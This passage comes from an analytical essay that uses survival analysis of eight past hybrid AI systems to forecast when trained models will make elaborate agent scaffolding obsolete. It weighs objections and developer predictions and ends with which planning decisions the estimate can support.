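1 − S(k · t) / S(k · 2).

With k = 2, scaffolding is already four years into its stage, measured at the pace of the past cases. The chance that the stage ends is 17 percent by 2028 and 58 percent by 2029, a level the main calculation doesn't reach until 2034. With k = 4, the chance is at least 50 percent by 2027. A higher k also means that scaffolding has already outlasted more of the past cases. With k = 2, it has outlasted stereo depth, and the chance of an ending by 2027 falls to zero.

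The best support for expecting scaffolding to be replaced faster than earlier hybrid systems were comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024, which is 2.2 times as fast. (METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent.) But a better model can raise the scores of both harnesses, and the forecast event depends on the difference between those scores.

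The eight cases don't show hybrid stages getting shorter. Of the five that began between 2013 and 2017, one ended after three years, one took nine, and three are still running, even though computing power grew enormously. A modest speed-up seems reasonable, but k = 4 is hard to justify. Giving k = 1 and k = 2 equal weight puts the chance at about 35 percent by 2029 and a little over 40 percent by 2031.

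Deployment is a separate matter because much of the work doesn't depend on the model's quality. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that teams often spend development time on security, permissions, saved state and harness tuning before an agent can go into production. Anthropic has a reason to stress this work because it sells a product that does it, but the tasks are real. In speech recognition, the crossover came after seven years and the industry's switch took at least four more. If research had gone twice as fast and the switch had taken just as long, the total would have fallen by about a third, from eleven years to seven and a half.

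### Other adjustments

The remaining differences between agents and the past cases have opposite effects on the forecast. Scaffolds, like translation cascades, can use a better model as soon as it appears, which favours a longer hybrid stage. But developers can also generate practice tasks that are scored automatically, and this should shorten the stage, at least in coding.

It's easy to adjust too much. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version of reference-class forecasting in which the forecaster first judges where the new case falls among the old ones. The last two steps then correct that judgement, because it is probably biased. One way to do this is

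corrected estimate = class value + r · (own estimate − class value),

where r is between 0 and 1 and depends on how well such judgements have predicted results before. In the main calculation, scaffolding has an even chance of ending within about eight years. Somebody who studies agents closely might expect two. With r = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.3 · (2 − 8), or 6.2 years, which means 2032. Nobody has a long record of forecasts about scaffolds, so a high r would be hard to defend.

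### What would change the estimate

A forecaster should write down beforehand which results would count. For this event, these seem the most useful:

- Starace's comparison, repeated with identical tools, shows no gap. This makes an early ending more likely.
- Developers find a way to train on whole tasks that have no automatic score. This also makes an early ending more likely.
- Each new model gains more from a planner and reviewer than the last one did. This makes a long stage more likely.

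The main calculation gives odds of 2 to 5 (29 percent) that the stage ends by 2031. If the first result is three times as likely when the stage will end by then as when it won't, observing it raises the odds to 6 to 5 (55 percent). One careful experiment could therefore change the forecast more than most of the choices of dates.

### Objections

**Eight cases are too few.** D'Arrigo and colleagues also give Greenwood's formula for the uncertainty of the estimate:

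Var S(t) = S(t)² · Σ dⱼ / (nⱼ · (nⱼ − dⱼ)).

For stages that have lasted past two years, Greenwood's method gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 86 percent for the chance of ending by 2033. Even that range is too narrow, since *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* notes that the method underestimates the variance. The interval also applies to one year at a time, not to the whole survival curve. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated studies with 200 cases each, and in 61 percent of them the true curve went outside the 95 percent limits at some point.

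Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, separates reference classes from analogies, which have smaller samples and weaker similarities. By that standard, the eight AI tasks are an analogy, even though we can do arithmetic on them. The arithmetic is still useful because it rules out confident forecasts in either direction, such as a 95 percent chance that end-to-end learning replaces scaffolding by 2028, or only a 5 percent chance that it does by 2034.

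**The cases aren't independent.** One way to allow for this is to count the three crossovers of 2016 and 2017 (text translation, stereo depth and speech recognition) as a single case, using their median length of seven years. That leaves six cases. The chance of a crossover by 2033 rises only from 46 to 47 percent, but the interval now runs from 0 to 95 percent.

A more serious version of this objection is that if a wave of new methods ends many hybrids at once, the age of a stage matters less than whether a new wave has begun. The hybrid stage ended after three years in stereo depth and after ten in text translation, in much the same period. Training agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks may be another such wave. If so, the calculation puts the ending too late. A forecaster can allow for this with a larger k, but the eight cases don't show how much larger it should be.

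The forecaster can choose the dates, and the table of alternatives shows how much that choice matters. The remedy is to set the dates before calculating and to publish the versions that use other dates alongside the forecast.

**The parts will disappear at different times.** Suppose a scaffold has four parts that training could absorb, and each has a 46 percent chance of being gone by 2033. If they disappear independently, the chance that at least one is gone by then is 92 percent, and the chance that all four are gone is 5 percent. If they all depend on the same advance, both figures are 46 percent. Scaffolding could therefore shrink soon and still be around in 2033.

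**Engineers will keep building new scaffolds for harder tasks.** Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, explains that Anthropic first ran each agent in a single container, a sealed-off computing environment, because earlier models couldn't manage several. When models improved, the single container became a limitation, so the team built a system that lets one agent work in many. Better models led to more structure in this case, so the forecast has to name a fixed set of tasks and can't predict an end to scaffolding in general.

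### What developers predict

In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called harnesses a crutch and predicted that they would "eventually be washed away by scale". His main evidence was that engineers had built systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning, and reasoning models then did better when simply given the question. He expected the scaffolds around reasoning models to be replaced in the same way.

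Brown gave no end date, so a stage that lasts beyond 2034 wouldn't contradict him. He advised developers not to spend six months on something they might throw away six months later. That advice was about particular pieces of software, while the 14 percent chance by 2027 is for the end of the whole period in which some elaborate harness still wins, so his shorter timescale doesn't contradict the calculation. He also thought a model should have tools, such as one that checks whether a chess move is legal, so the minimal harness in the forecast event is close to what he expects.

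Anthropic's engineers are more specific about what will go and what will stay. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, which made the resets useless. The engineers expect harnesses to keep changing, but they also expect Claude to keep needing a lasting record of its work and somewhere to run code. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (April 2026) accordingly treats deciding what to remove as part of designing a harness.

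In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani argues against waiting for the next model. He blames the harness for most of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do, and recommends turning each mistake an agent makes into a permanent rule or check. GPT-6 has been released since then, and its ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support both to waiting and to improving the harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a harness with better memory added another 37. But the Anthropic example shows that a rule written for one model's mistakes can be useless for the next.

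None of these predictions includes a probability or a year, so we can't use later events to check whether they were well calibrated. Their one point of agreement with the calculation is that particular pieces can become obsolete long before the whole stage ends.

### Which decisions the estimate can support

The estimate is good enough for decisions that depend on rough odds over several years. A team can probably justify building a planning component that pays for itself within a year, provided the component helps with today's models and is easy to remove. A component that needs seven years to pay for itself has close to even odds of lasting that long in the main calculation, and worse odds if progress has sped up. Brown's advice on fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a company's own data, suggests that collecting data is a safer investment because the data remains useful when a better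 model arrives.

Organisations that measure what AI agents can do should plan to keep testing models with elaborate scaffolds for several more years. If they test only with minimal ones, they may underestimate what a model can achieve in somebody else's scaffold.

A team can't use the estimate to decide which component to delete this month. To decide that, it needs to run its own tasks with the component switched off each time it changes models. The estimate is also too imprecise to support a contract or staffing plan that depends on scaffolds disappearing in a particular year, because reasonable choices of dates change it by several years. It doesn't apply to permissions and sandboxes, which remain in place after the event it forecasts.
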